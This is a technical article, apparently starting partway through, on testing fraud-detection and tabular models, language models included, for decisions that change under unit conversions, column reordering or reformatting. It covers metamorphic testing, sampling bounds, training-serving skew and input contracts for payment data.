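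The cube root, which is closer to a logarithm, lowered performance by about a point or less. Mitra's drop under the softened exponential is puzzling, since a strictly increasing function should leave quantiles unchanged. Rounding may be the cause, if the function pushed some different values so close together that the computer stored them as equal. These figures don't measure how many individual decisions changed.

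### Rows written out as text

A general language model receives the table as text, so renaming or reformatting a column directly changes its input. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) used artificial data to measure the effect. The target was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise, with 4,000 training rows and 1,000 test rows. GPT-4o-mini either received 10, 20 or 500 labelled rows in its prompt or learned from all 4,000 through fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights.

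They then renamed the variables (from "X0" to "First_Variable", for example), shuffled the columns, wrote the rows as JSON instead of sentences, shortened the numbers from 15 to 10 digits and changed the order of the rows. Their measure of sensitivity is

|MAE before − MAE after| / MAE before × 100%,

where MAE is the mean absolute error of the predictions.

Renaming the variables had the largest effect. With ten rows in the prompt, it changed the error by 26% when the variables were normally distributed and by 82% when they were exponentially distributed. Fine-tuning reduced this effect to about 2%. Reordering the columns changed the error by between 0.07% and 12%, depending on the setting. For normally distributed variables, switching to JSON changed the error by 6% to 8% when the rows were in the prompt, but by 24% after fine-tuning.

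Average error can stay almost the same even when individual predictions change. When Liu and his co-authors shuffled the columns in a prompt with 20 rows and normally distributed variables, the average error changed by only 0.08%, but individual predictions changed significantly more than when they sent the same prompt twice.

TabPFN was far less sensitive. With all 4,000 rows as context, shuffling the columns changed its error by 0.75% on average, or less than 0.001 on an error of about 0.088. With 20 rows, the error changed by 3.04%. A random forest's error changed by 0.01% after a shuffle and by 0.14% with a new random seed. TabPFN gave identical predictions on identical input, so its changes came from the new column order. Whether 0.75% matters depends on how many payments lie near the threshold, which average error doesn't measure.

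Telling the language model to ignore row order did not reliably make it less sensitive to that order. Reversing ten example rows in the prompt changed GPT-4o-mini's error by 69%, and by 44% when the prompt also said that the rows were in no particular order. With 500 rows, adding that statement raised the change from 2% to 6%.

To look for a cause, the researchers examined the attention weights in Llama-3-8B, an open model with similar weaknesses. Rows at the beginning and end of the prompt received more attention than those in the middle, as did columns at the beginning and end of a row. When the researchers shuffled the columns, the extra attention went to whichever columns were now at the ends. This fits the sensitivity to order, but it is only a correlation, because they did not change the attention weights to see whether the predictions would become more stable.

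### Seven newer models under 21 rewrites

GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B are old models, and predicting a number is a different task from making a yes/no decision. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, October 2026) tested seven more recent systems on classification. Three were ordinary language models, and four were typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Two of the typed decision models, Clef and Kev-27B, share a base model with Qwen3.8-27B, one of the ordinary language models.

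Zhang and his co-authors used 21 types of rewrite. Some changed the question, for example by reversing the answer options, and others changed the table. The researchers checked that they could recover the original request from each rewritten one. In row classification, six rewrites changed the table: two new column orders and four new formats (a list, sentences, JSON and a Markdown table). Each column's name, description and value moved together. The researchers also sent the original request a second time to get a re-run rate. The table shows the percentage of 3,481 rows, from ten datasets, on which the decision changed.

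| Model | Same request again | Columns shuffled | Columns reversed | At least one of six table rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 15.9 | 17.5 | 33.8 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 15.0 | 17.6 | 31.7 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 18.5 | 19.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 35.5 |

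For most of these models, noise explains little of the effect. Kev-27B changed 0.6% of its decisions when given the same request again. At that rate, six independent re-runs would change at most 3.6% of rows, far below the observed 32.2%. GPT-6 Luna is different because it ran with random sampling. Its re-run rate was 13.3%, so six independent re-runs could change up to 57.5% of rows, and noise alone could account for the observed 42.8%. However, 20% to 23% of its decisions changed under each new column order, well above the re-run rate.

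Overall performance changed much less than individual decisions did. Shuffling the columns changed 15.9% of Jev's decisions but lowered its Macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for each class, only from 52.1 to 51.6. Across all models, the new column orders changed Macro-F1 by at most 4.2 points and the new formats by up to about 7. Many of the changed decisions were on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as they were wrong, so gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

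The original format, which listed the column descriptions and then a bare array of values, was the weakest for six of the seven models. Writing each column name next to its value as JSON raised Jev's Macro-F1 from 52.1 to 56.4. A team that must use such a model could therefore gain accuracy by choosing a better format, and should then keep to it.

A count of changed decisions is hard to interpret by itself, because a harmless change can alter more decisions than a serious error. In one control test, the researchers deliberately attached column names to the wrong values, as if the amount were labelled "hour". This changed 12.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's decisions, while a harmless shuffle changed 20.4%. But the model's Macro-F1 fell from 52.2 to 44.1 with the wrong names and barely changed after the shuffle.

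The position of a row within a request can also affect the model's decision. In a separate anomaly-detection task, each request contained 15 samples, and shuffling them changed between 7% and 25% of decisions, depending on the model. If a bank sends payments in batches, the decision on one payment could therefore depend on its position in the batch.

The models differed more when the question changed. Reversing or renaming the answer options changed 2% to 8% of the row classifications of Jev, Clef and Kev-27B. Clef's software sorts the options before the model reads them, which explains part of its stability. GPT-6 Luna Decisions always gave the same answer to an identical request, but reversing the options changed 23% of its decisions, so consistent answers across re-runs do not imply robustness.

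### Confidence as a sign of fragile decisions

Zhang and his co-authors call a decision fragile if at least one rewrite of the table changes it. They asked whether a model's confidence in its original answer indicates which decisions are fragile. For a decision model, confidence is the probability of the chosen answer. For the ordinary language models, it is the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the original decision.

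For the four decision models, confidence was a strong signal of fragility. In the most confident quarter of rows, 0.9% to 3.1% of decisions were fragile, compared with 77% to 81% in the least confident quarter. Repeated draws were a less consistent signal. In the most confident quarter, 2.6% of Qwen3.8-27B's decisions were fragile, compared with 20.2% of GPT-6 Luna's and 26.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Asking a language model to state its own confidence gave the weakest signal.

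The researchers suggest that a rewrite shifts each answer's margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of the best and second-best options, by a small amount that hardly depends on the row. Only answers with small margins would then change. For the decision models, flip rates predicted from this assumption closely matched the observed rates.

High confidence is a much weaker sign that a decision is correct. Among Jev's row classifications, 23% were wrong but did not change under any table rewrite, so a stability test would not find them. Their average confidence was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 for stable, correct decisions.

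Fraud teams would also have to adapt the measure, because they rarely use a threshold of 0.5. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.04 has a confidence of 0.96 by this definition, since "legitimate" is the more likely class. But 0.04 is just above the lower threshold of 0.0373 in Deng's experiments. Lowering the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 0.1 would reduce the probability to about 0.036 and change the decision from review to approval. The distance between the payment's log-odds and the threshold's is therefore a better guide to how easily the decision could change than the probability of the more likely class.

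### From these tables to a payment model

None of these studies tested column order or format on payment fraud data. The Morgan Stanley study used 49 tables, none with more than 2,000 rows, and two of them cover credit applications. Arbel et al. used artificial tables and a general benchmark collection, and Liu et al. used only artificial data. Zhang et al. do not name a fraud dataset.

The 15% to 23% figure therefore does not predict the flip rate for payments. Without labelled examples, the seven models reached a Macro-F1 of only 44 to 62, so many of their decisions were close to guesses. Most payments are legitimate and may lie far from the threshold, which would lower the overall flip rate. The few payments that raise an alarm are more likely to lie near the threshold, so a bank should count flips among them separately.

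In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) wrote out 16,140 transactions from a live payment stream at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, as text for a language model to score. Given only the current payment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a smaller share of frauds than the tree model CatBoost, by 21.6 percentage points. When the text also included the customer's recent transactions, it caught 5.0 points more than CatBoost. The order of those past transactions matters because it shows a sudden burst of payments, so a tester may reorder the fields within each transaction but not the transactions themselves. The model returned only a risk level from 1 to 5, with payments blocked from level 4, so a tester could not see how close a payment was to the next level. Because of the cost, the researchers did not repeat the full run, so the re-run rate is unknown.

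A bank with enough labelled data may not need this kind of model. In tests by Zhang and his co-authors, trained models and TabPFN-3.5 matched or beat every language and decision model with about 64 or more labelled rows. With 64 rows, the best decision model had a Macro-F1 of 69.3, the best trained model 69.4 and TabPFN-3.5 70.8. LightGBM reached 80.0 with the whole training set, while no decision model exceeded 73.0 when given as many rows as its context could hold.

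The number 64 does not apply directly to fraud. At the fraud rate of the European card data, 64 randomly chosen payments would contain a fraud only about one time in ten. The relevant count is the number of known frauds, and an established card issuer has hundreds or thousands. A shortage of labels is more likely to be a problem for a new payment product, where a language model might be useful at first. *SR-Fraud* also suggests that a language model could be useful for reading transaction histories that a table of features summarises poorly.

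Unit conversions and renamed columns remain almost untested for these models. Zhang and his co-authors state that their rewrites include neither. The 82% change after renaming in the older experiment came from GPT-4o-mini on artificial data, so it shows that renaming is a risk but doesn't measure the size of that risk in current models. None of the four robustness studies converted dollars to cents and measured how the predictions changed. For a language model, that conversion replaces "57.16" with "5716" and changes the unit in the description, and the model has to connect the two. The closest test by Zhang and his co-authors wrote numbers with three decimals instead of two in the anomaly-detection task. This changed 8.4% of the decisions of GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which changed none when it received the same request again. Some of these changes may be justified, because the third decimal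 can contain new information. Writing 57.16 as 57.160 would avoid this doubt, because it adds a digit but no information.

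## Testing for changed decisions

A robustness test compares the system's decision on a payment with its decision on a rewritten version of the same payment, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the payment was fraudulent. Measuring accuracy does require this information, which can be slow to arrive. A bank may learn only weeks later, from a chargeback, that a payment it approved was fraudulent.

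Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with a program that calculates a standard deviation. The tester may not know the correct result for a long list of numbers, but shuffling the list should not change the result, and doubling every number should double it. A program that breaks either rule has a fault.

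A metamorphic relation can therefore predict a change as well as the absence of one. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) uses such a rule for linear support vector machines. Going from input x to 2x must change the score by the same amount as going from 2x to 3x. The same holds for the sum z inside a logistic regression. In the earlier model with z = −6 + 0.0001 × amount, amounts of 90,000, 180,000 and 270,000 cents give z = 3, 12 and 21, so both steps are 9. A tester can check this on a trained model without access to the training program.

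### The procedure

1. Choose one change from the specification, such as dollars to cents, and write down the expected result.
2. Decide whether to keep the trained model or to retrain it on rewritten data.
3. Rewrite a sample of payments, and check that reversing the change restores every record.
4. Score both versions of each payment.
5. Compare the scores and the decisions.
6. Score the unchanged payments again (or retrain on unchanged data), and report the re-run rate beside the flip rate.
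7. Trace each flip to its cause.

In a fixed-model test, the tester has to enter the rewritten payment at the start of the system and specify its new convention. Passing 900 straight to a model that expects 9 only shows how the model responds to a different amount. If the tester sends "900, in cents" to the step that reads the unit, the test covers the conversion, the features, the model and the threshold.

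```
for each payment p in the sample:
    a = score(p,           unit = "dollars")
    r = score(p,           unit = "dollars")
    b = score(in_cents(p), unit = "cents")

re-run rate = share of payments where a and r lead to different decisions
flip rate   = share of payments where a and b lead to different decisions
```

Here `score` sends a payment through the whole system, and `in_cents` converts every amount of money in the record. Each call has to start from the same customer history. The Fraud Detection Handbook's features include the current payment when counting the customer's payments in the last day. If the system stored the payment after each call, the count would rise by one with each new call, and the tester might blame the unit change for the resulting difference.

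The system may also reject the version in cents with an error message. This is safer than a wrong decision, but the system still can't process the payment, so the tester should count rejections separately.

A case that should fail is also useful. If payment amounts are converted to cents but still labelled as dollars, $9 becomes $900, and at least some scores should change. If none do, the altered data may not be reaching the model, for example because the system looks up a stored score for any payment number it has seen before.

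A fixed-model test of column order has the same form, with shuffled columns and their names in place of the new unit. A refit test needs several training runs:

```
for seed = 1 to 10:
    A[seed] = train(data in original column order, seed)
    B[seed] = train(data in new column order, seed)

re-run rate = average disagreement between A[i] and A[j], for all i ≠ j
flip rate   = average disagreement between A[i] and B[j], for all i ≠ j
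```

Disagreement is the share of test payments on which two models make different decisions. Both averages compare models with different seeds, so they should be about equal if column order has no effect of its own. Comparing only A[1] with B[1], A[2] with B[2] and so on would make the averages less comparable, because models that share a seed can be more alike than models from independent runs. If the team normally chooses a new decision threshold after training, each run should include that step.

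Fixing the seed does not always make training repeatable. Dwarakanath and colleagues found that an image-recognition network gave identical results with a fixed seed on an ordinary processor, but different results on a graphics processor. They suspected NVIDIA's software libraries but could not establish the cause. A team should therefore measure the re-run rate on the hardware it uses for the real model. Refit tests of large networks can also take a lot of computing time. The 392 training runs in this study took 163 days, even with only a tenth of the images.

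### Why not subtract the re-run rate

The flip rate minus the re-run rate can be small even when the change has a large effect, so it is not a reliable measure of that effect.

Suppose a language model scores 10,000 payments. It has a 50% chance of blocking each of 400 payments, and its decisions on the rest never change. Decisions from two runs on unchanged data will differ on about 200 payments, a re-run rate of 2%. Suppose a new column order then raises the chance of blocking each of those 400 payments to 90%. Decisions under the old and new orders will still differ on about 200 payments, because a decision with a 50% chance of going either way matches any independent second decision half the time.

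Subtraction gives an effect of zero, even though the model now blocks about 360 of these payments instead of 200. Counting the flips in each direction shows the change. Between two ordinary runs, about 100 payments go from approved to blocked and about 100 go from blocked to approved. After the reordering, about 180 become blocked and only 20 become approved.

### Measuring what changed

Accuracy can stay the same while decisions change. For example, a system might flag 12 of the 17 frauds in a set of 10,000 payments, along with 8 legitimate payments. After a formatting change, it might again flag 12 frauds and 8 legitimate payments, but include 3 frauds and 5 legitimate payments that it did not flag before.

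| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| Share of frauds caught | 12 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Payments that lost their flag | – | 8, including 3 frauds |
| Payments that gained a flag | – | 8, including 3 frauds |

The overall flip rate is only 16 in 10,000, or 0.16%, but 8 of the 20 original alarms, or 40%, have disappeared. A team should therefore report the flip rate among originally flagged payments as well as the overall rate.

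The cancellation follows from simple arithmetic. With only two possible decisions, every flip turns a right decision into a wrong one or a wrong one into a right one. If b decisions out of n go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, then

change in accuracy = (c − b)/n, and flip rate = (b + c)/n.

In the example, b and c are both 8. A change in accuracy therefore gives only a lower limit on the flip rate. The October 2026 study of rewritten tables found the same pattern in real models.

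A change can lose the bank money even when the number of frauds caught stays the same. If the three newly missed frauds were worth $1,800 each and the three newly caught ones $60 each, the change costs the bank $5,220. A test report should therefore give separate totals for the value of newly missed frauds, newly caught frauds, and legitimate payments that the system newly blocks or sends for review.

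Comparing scores can reveal a problem before any decision changes, because a score can move without crossing the threshold. The largest score shift is most informative when measured in log-odds. A move from 0.001 to 0.010 and a move from 0.500 to 0.509 are both 0.009 in probability, but in log-odds the first is 2.31 and the second 0.04. For each payment whose decision flipped, the tester should also record how far the original score was from the threshold. Flips close to the threshold can result from tiny numerical differences, while a flip far from it suggests a serious fault such as a missed unit conversion.

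If investigators review the 100 highest-scoring cards each day, the tester has to apply the scaling, ordering or encoding change to a whole day's payments together, because each card's rank depends on the others' scores. The number of cards that drop off the list always equals the number that join it, so the most useful figure is how many cards were replaced.

Ready-made tests may be far too lenient for fraud. Giskard's *Metamorphic tests*, documentation for a Python library that tests models, describes an invariance test that passes if the share of rows with an unchanged prediction is above a limit, which is 0.5 by default. In the example above, a fault that switched off all 20 alarms would leave 99.8% of decisions unchanged, so the model would pass even with a limit of 0.99. The test can also run on a chosen subset, such as the payments that the model originally flagged, where the same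 fault would change every decision. An optional setting returns the changed rows when the test fails, which helps trace the cause.

Another of Giskard's invariance tests compares average scores, and its default settings allow the average to move by almost 0.1 in either direction. With a large sample, a model with an average fraud score of 0.002 could pass even if the average rose to 0.09. The test would also miss increases in some scores that were cancelled out by equal decreases in others.

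### How many payments to test

If a test of 1,000 payments finds no flips, the true flip rate may still be above zero. For a true rate p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003,

so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. For a bank that handles a million payments, that is still up to 3,000 changed decisions. A good shortcut for n cases without a flip is 3/n.

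Frauds need to be sampled separately because a random sample contains so few of them. At the fraud rate of the European card data, 10,000 random payments contain about 17 frauds. If none of the 17 flips, the upper bound on the flip rate for frauds is still about 16%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 frauds without a flip, and a random sample would need about 173,000 payments to contain that many. Taking known frauds from past records is much easier. Even if none of the 492 frauds in the European data flipped, the bound would only fall to 0.6%.

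Payments near the threshold also need a separate sample, because small score changes are most likely to alter the decision there. For the lower threshold of 0.0373 in Deng's experiments, a margin of 0.25 in log-odds on each side covers scores from about 0.029 to 0.047. The tester should choose these payments by their score before the change. Ordinary payments still need testing, since a wrong unit can move even a score far from the threshold across it.

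The three groups then have to count in proportion to their size. The numbers below are invented, for a bank with a million payments.

| Group | Payments | Tested | Flips | Flip rate | Estimated flips in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known frauds | 1,700 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 34 |
| Legitimate, near the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 600 |
| Other legitimate payments | 978,300 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0, but up to about 2,900 |

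The estimate for the whole bank is 634 flips, or 0.06% of payments. Dividing the 36 observed flips by the 2,300 tested payments would give 1.6%, about 25 times too high, because the sample contains a much larger share of difficult cases than normal traffic does.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ordinary payments. With a fast model such as boosted trees, the tester could score 100,000 of them. If none flipped, the upper bound for that group would fall from 2,900 flips to about 29. Scoring that many with a language model may be too expensive.

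These bounds assume independent random draws from the payments that matter. A thousand payments by twenty customers contain less information than a thousand by different customers, because one faulty customer history can affect many payments. A sample without yen payments can't reveal a fault in yen conversion.

### Tracing a flip

The tester should compare the two versions of a payment after each step to find the first step where they differ but should match. If the test changes dollars to cents, the amounts should be identical once the system has converted the cents back to dollars. If one amount is still a hundred times the other, the conversion did not run.

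If the amounts differ only in the last digit, the cause is probably rounding. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 35 divided by 100 gives 0.35, but 35 times 0.01 gives 0.35000000000000003. A tree that tests whether the amount is at most 0.35 would send these two values to different branches. Replacing the multiplication with a division removes the difference.

If the features match exactly and only the scores differ, the tester should check the column order in the model's input and then the re-run rate. When many decisions change, the pattern of score changes can help identify the cause. If a logistic regression uses the raw amount, equal shifts in z suggest a wrong origin, and shifts proportional to the amount suggest a wrong unit. An outdated merchant-code table affects only payments with the renumbered codes.

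### Faults in Weka

The best-documented use of rescaling and column reordering as tests is by Xie and colleagues, who examined the nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes programs in Weka 3.5.7. Their eleven relations included multiplying columns by one constant and adding another, reordering columns, renumbering classes, and duplicating or removing training rows. They trained each program on random numbers, changed the data according to a relation, trained again and compared the predictions.

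Xie and colleagues distinguish necessary relations, which every correct program must satisfy, from those that users would merely expect. For nearest neighbours, it is a necessary relation that reordering the columns leaves the prediction unchanged, because the distance is a sum over the columns and the order of a sum does not matter. Renumbering the classes can change the prediction of a correct program. If the three nearest neighbours have three different labels, Weka takes the first in its list, and a new numbering can put a different label first. Breaking a necessary relation proves that the program has a fault, but when it breaks an expected one, someone has to judge whether the behaviour is acceptable.

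Whether a relation is necessary can depend on the program's settings. Xie and colleagues' proof for rescaling in nearest neighbours multiplies every column by the same factor, but their relation lets a tester rescale only some columns. Converting only the amount to cents can change which neighbour is nearest, as in the earlier example with hours and dollars. Weka normally scales all columns to the same range before measuring distances, which probably explains why its program passed. A fraud team therefore has to derive each relation from its own system, including the preparation steps.

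Weka's naive Bayes program broke the rescaling relation, partly because of how it rounded numbers. For a column with the training values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the program calculated the average gap between neighbouring distinct values, (3 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67, and rounded every value to the nearest multiple of that gap. The training values became 2.67, 5.33, 8, 8 and 10.67, with a mean of 6.93. A new value of 6 became 5.33, which is below the mean.

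Adding 1 to the whole column changes the training values to 3, 6, 8, 8 and 11, which round to the same five numbers as before. But the new value becomes 7, which rounds to 8 and is then above the mean. The prediction can change even though every value has moved by the same amount. Multiplying the column by 100 would not reveal this fault, because the gap would grow by the same factor. A team that tests only the switch from dollars to cents could miss it, so adding a constant needs a separate test.

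### How many faults the method catches

Xie and colleagues also measured how often their relations detect faults. They used a program that inserts small errors into code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and produced 24 usable faulty versions of the nearest-neighbour program and 26 of naive Bayes. They tested each version with 300 random inputs.

| Relation | Nearest neighbours: faults caught, of 24 | Naive Bayes: faults caught, of 26 |
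|---|---|---|
| Rescaling columns | 0 | 18 |
| Reordering columns | 4 | 14 |
| Renumbering classes | 15 | 17 |
| All relations together | 19 | 20 |

In naive Bayes, the rescaling relation caught 18 of the 26 faults, including every fault that the reordering relation caught. In nearest neighbours, the two relations together caught only 4 of the 24 faults, so a test that works well for one kind of model may find little in another.

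One of those four faults shows why good accuracy is not enough. The correct program adds the squared differences over all columns, but the faulty version overwrote the total at each column, so only the last column counted. On simulated data with clearly different classes, the faulty version's cross-validation error rate was still only 1.55%. The correct program's was 0.06%, but someone without that comparison would have had little reason for concern. Reordering the columns put a different column last and changed the prediction for 7.7% of the test inputs.

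Some faults appear much less often. One error in naive Bayes broke the rescaling relation for only 0.37% of inputs, so a tester would need about 800 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Dwarakanath and colleagues also tested column order on a program that recognises handwritten digits. In six faulty versions, the program read each image's label from the wrong column of the data file. Shuffling the pixel columns and retraining exposed all six faults, because a different pixel then replaced the label. Reordering the training rows did not expose these faults in the linear version, since each row kept its wrong label. Across this program and an image-recognition network, their tests caught 71% of the seeded faults.

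*Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) proposes a way to choose among possible tests by measuring how much the code that runs for the original input differs from the code that runs for the rewritten input. A fault in code that only one input uses can make the results disagree. In a payment system, amounts in cents, decimal commas and old merchant codes may each trigger a conversion step that the original payment skips. The measure is only a guide, because the column shuffle exposed the six label faults even though both versions of the data probably ran almost the same code.

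In a larger experiment, Saha and Kanewala inserted 709 faults into Weka's nearest-neighbour program. The eleven relations caught only 105 of them, or 14.8%, compared with 79% in the study by Xie and colleagues. Saha and Kanewala attribute the drop to the narrow selection of fault types in the earlier study.

The number of test inputs may also have contributed. Saha and Kanewala used ten random inputs for each relation in at least some of their experiments, while the earlier study used 300. In the earlier study, a relation failed on average for 3.65% of inputs to a faulty nearest-neighbour program. A fault that appears at this rate has a 31% chance of showing up in ten inputs, but is almost certain to show up in 300.

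Their figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison, the same relations caught 43.6% of 100 randomly chosen faults from one fault-inserting program and 35.1% of 100 from another. Both rates are far above 14.8%, although the faults seem to come from the same pool of 709. Neither 14.8% nor 79% is a reliable forecast for a fraud system, where faults in units, column order and code tables may be more common than a wrong sign in the distance formula.

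### Business expectations in credit scoring

Tests on lending models are closer to fraud detection, but they check a different property. Ying's doctoral thesis, *Addressing the Performance Challenges of Metamorphic Testing* (2024), examines models that predict whether a borrower will default on a mortgage. Its relations describe what a lender would expect. For example, if a borrower's credit score rises by 10% and everything else stays the same, the predicted probability of default should not rise. This relation is not an invariance, because the borrower's data has changed in a meaningful way and the prediction may fall.

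One boosted-tree model broke this rule for a borrower with a credit score of 661. When Ying raised the score to 727, the model's predicted probability of default rose from 15.0% to 17.7%.

The table shows how often boosted trees did this on American mortgages from 2016. It counts only cases where the probability rose by at least one percentage point.

| Number of trees | AUC | Loans for which a better credit score raised the predicted risk |
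|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.721 | 0.02% |
| 60 | 0.730 | 1.62% |
| 70 | 0.730 | 26.07% |
| 80 | 0.731 | 24.82% |
| 1,000 | 0.679 | 14.76% |

Going from 60 to 70 trees left the AUC unchanged but raised the share of violations from under 2% to 26%. Selecting the model with the highest AUC would have led to 80 trees and violations on about a quarter of the loans. On mortgages from 2018, however, the same change from 60 to 70 trees made almost no difference, so the jump is not a general property of boosted trees. *Metamorphic Testing and exploration for Machine Learning credit score models* (2025), a journal article on the same approach, reports that random forests violated such rules more often than boosted trees or neural networks, and that traditional performance measures did not reveal the violations.

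With 60 trees, Ying found violations for 1.62% of the loans when raising only the credit score. When Ying also lowered the borrower's debt relative to income and the loan relative to the property's value, the figure fell to 0.22%. These extra changes should also lower the predicted risk, so they can mask a wrong response to the credit score. Two formatting faults in a fraud system could also offset each other. The procedure therefore starts with one change at a time, and combinations can be tested once each change has passed separately.

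A fraud team could write its own expectations, such as that a higher past fraud share at a terminal should never lower a payment's fraud score. These expectations can be wrong, because a shop with many past frauds may have replaced its terminal, and its recent payments may be safer than those of a shop with slightly fewer past frauds. The altered values must also be possible. Multiplying a credit score above 772 by 1.1 takes it past the scale's maximum of 850. The team should therefore judge each violation of a business expectation individually and report these violations separately from the flip rate.

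### What a pass cannot show

A model that approves every payment catches no fraud, but it passes every invariance test because its decisions stay the same when the units, column order or merchant codes change.

In a less extreme example from Ying's results, a neural network with one neuron in each of its three hidden layers violated none of the five relations on the 2016 mortgages, but its AUC was only 0.585, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing. A flip rate is therefore useful only alongside the share of frauds caught and the share of alarms that are correct. The deliberately mislabelled payment, $9 sent as $900, also helps identify a model that ignores the amount, because its output will not change.

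A system can also be consistently wrong. For example, the Fraud Detection Handbook's code wrongly marks a payment at 06:40 as a night payment. Converting the amount to cents or reordering the columns doesn't change this, so both versions of the payment get the same wrong flag and the test passes. To find such an error, someone has to compare the feature with its written definition.

The result applies to the versions of the model, libraries and code tables that the tester used, so a team should repeat the test when any of them changes. It also covers only declared changes. If a supplier starts sending amounts in cents without telling the bank, only checks on live data can detect the switch.

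## Stopping bad inputs before they reach the model

A fraud model that passes every test before release can still make wrong decisions if the live system calculates its features differently from the training program. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines this problem, training-serving skew, as a difference between the feature values in a model's training data and those it receives in production.

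### Comparing training and live features

In an engineering guide from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, Almeida distinguishes skew that exists when a model goes live from skew that appears later. Skew at launch usually comes from misunderstandings between the data scientists who train a model and the engineers who rebuild its features for live scoring. For example, a feature may count 30 days of purchases in training but only 15 in the live system. Later skew usually happens when another team's service changes or fails without notice.

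To detect either kind, the live system saves the features it used for each payment, along with the payment's identifier. A separate program then recalculates those features with the training code, and an engineer compares the two versions row by row. Almeida tracks the share of exact matches for each feature, the average difference and the percentiles of the differences. A match rate that drops suddenly and stays low usually means something upstream has changed.

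The pattern of mismatches often points to the cause. The table follows Almeida's examples.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every live value is missing | Training used information that does not exist yet at the time of payment | Remove the feature and retrain |
| Only some live values are missing | Time-outs or program errors | Repair the service |
| Mismatches only where one version has 0 | One program writes "missing" as 0 | Use the same marker in both |
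| Live values are usually higher | Live filter too loose, such as all purchases instead of settled ones | Correct the filter |
| Live values are usually lower | Live window too short, such as "since midnight" instead of "last 24 hours" | Correct the window |
| Payment appears only in the live data | Model scores payments outside its purpose, such as shop purchases in a model for online ones | Stop sending them to the model |

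Before the model affects any customer, a team can run this comparison in shadow mode, in which the model scores live payments but the system ignores its output.

The advice to log the features used in live scoring and train on those logs originally comes from Rule 29 of Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*. Training and live scoring then use the same values. For teams that can't log every case, the rule recommends logging a small fraction to check that the values match. When YouTube's home page switched to logging live features, quality improved and the code became simpler.

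Logging features makes training and live scoring agree, but the logged values can still be wrong, so someone has to check them. If a supplier sends amounts in cents for a month, that month's logged amounts are a hundred times too high, and the next model trains on them.

Another way to avoid skew is to use the same code in both places. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) claims that shared code and feature stores, which calculate and supply features centrally, guarantee identical transformations. However, *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a money-laundering detection system, tested on simulated payments, that had faults even though each of its 29 features had a single definition. Software translated the definitions into three programs, for historical data, data streams and live scoring. Automated tests found three faults that code reviewers had missed. One gave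 every new account a history of one earlier payment instead of none. Another mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing payments in the live program only.

Even correct shared code can supply outdated values, such as the terminal's fraud share from several hours before the payment.

### The input contract

The first defence for live payments is the input contract, a written specification that a program checks every request against. The example below is for the hypothetical card issuer with five inputs.

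| Field | Type | Unit or code table | Allowed values | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount | Text with two decimals | US dollars | 0.00 to 50,000.00 | Not allowed |
| average_amount_30d | Number | US dollars; current payment included | 0 to 50,000 | Not allowed |
| time | Whole number | Seconds since the start of 1970, UTC | Within five minutes of the server's clock | Not allowed |
| merchant_type | Text | Code table, version 12 | 300 listed types | "unknown" |
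| account_age | Whole number | Days | 0 to 20,000 | −1 |

The two-decimal rule for amounts catches some unit errors that a range check misses. If the supplier switches to cents, $57.16 arrives as "5716", which is within the allowed range but has no decimals. The rule won't catch the error if the supplier's software writes "5716.00".

The server can check a payment's timestamp more strictly because it should roughly match the server's own clock. In *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, Yan suggests rejecting implausible dates, such as those in the future. Rejecting timestamps more than five minutes from the server's time also catches a new time origin, milliseconds sent as seconds, and local time that is hours away from UTC. Payments that a terminal stores while offline need an exception.

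If amounts come in several currencies, the contract has to give a conversion factor for each. "Always use the smallest unit" is not a safe rule. The Icelandic króna no longer has a smaller unit, but the payment company Stripe still requires businesses to send 5 krónur as 500, for compatibility with older systems.

Feature names also need to be precise. Almeida prefers `num_transfers_last_24h` to `num_transfers_last_day`, which could mean either the last 24 hours or the time since midnight. For a payment at 00:00:31, the count could be six under the first reading and one under the second. Google's rules recommend naming an owner for each feature column so that engineers know whom to ask.

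Hundredfold errors occur in payment systems. In a post-mortem of an incident on 4 February 2025, the payment company OpenPath (2025) reports that it changed the format of an amount from "2500.0" to "2500", and some customers were charged $2,500 instead of $25. The fault began at 3:45, and alerts about declined payments revealed it four hours later. A receiving system that accepted only the agreed format could have refused the first request. Information Age's *Blunder sees Australians charged 100x more for car hire* (2026) describes a similar case, which American Express attributed to a decimal-point error in a payment processor's file.

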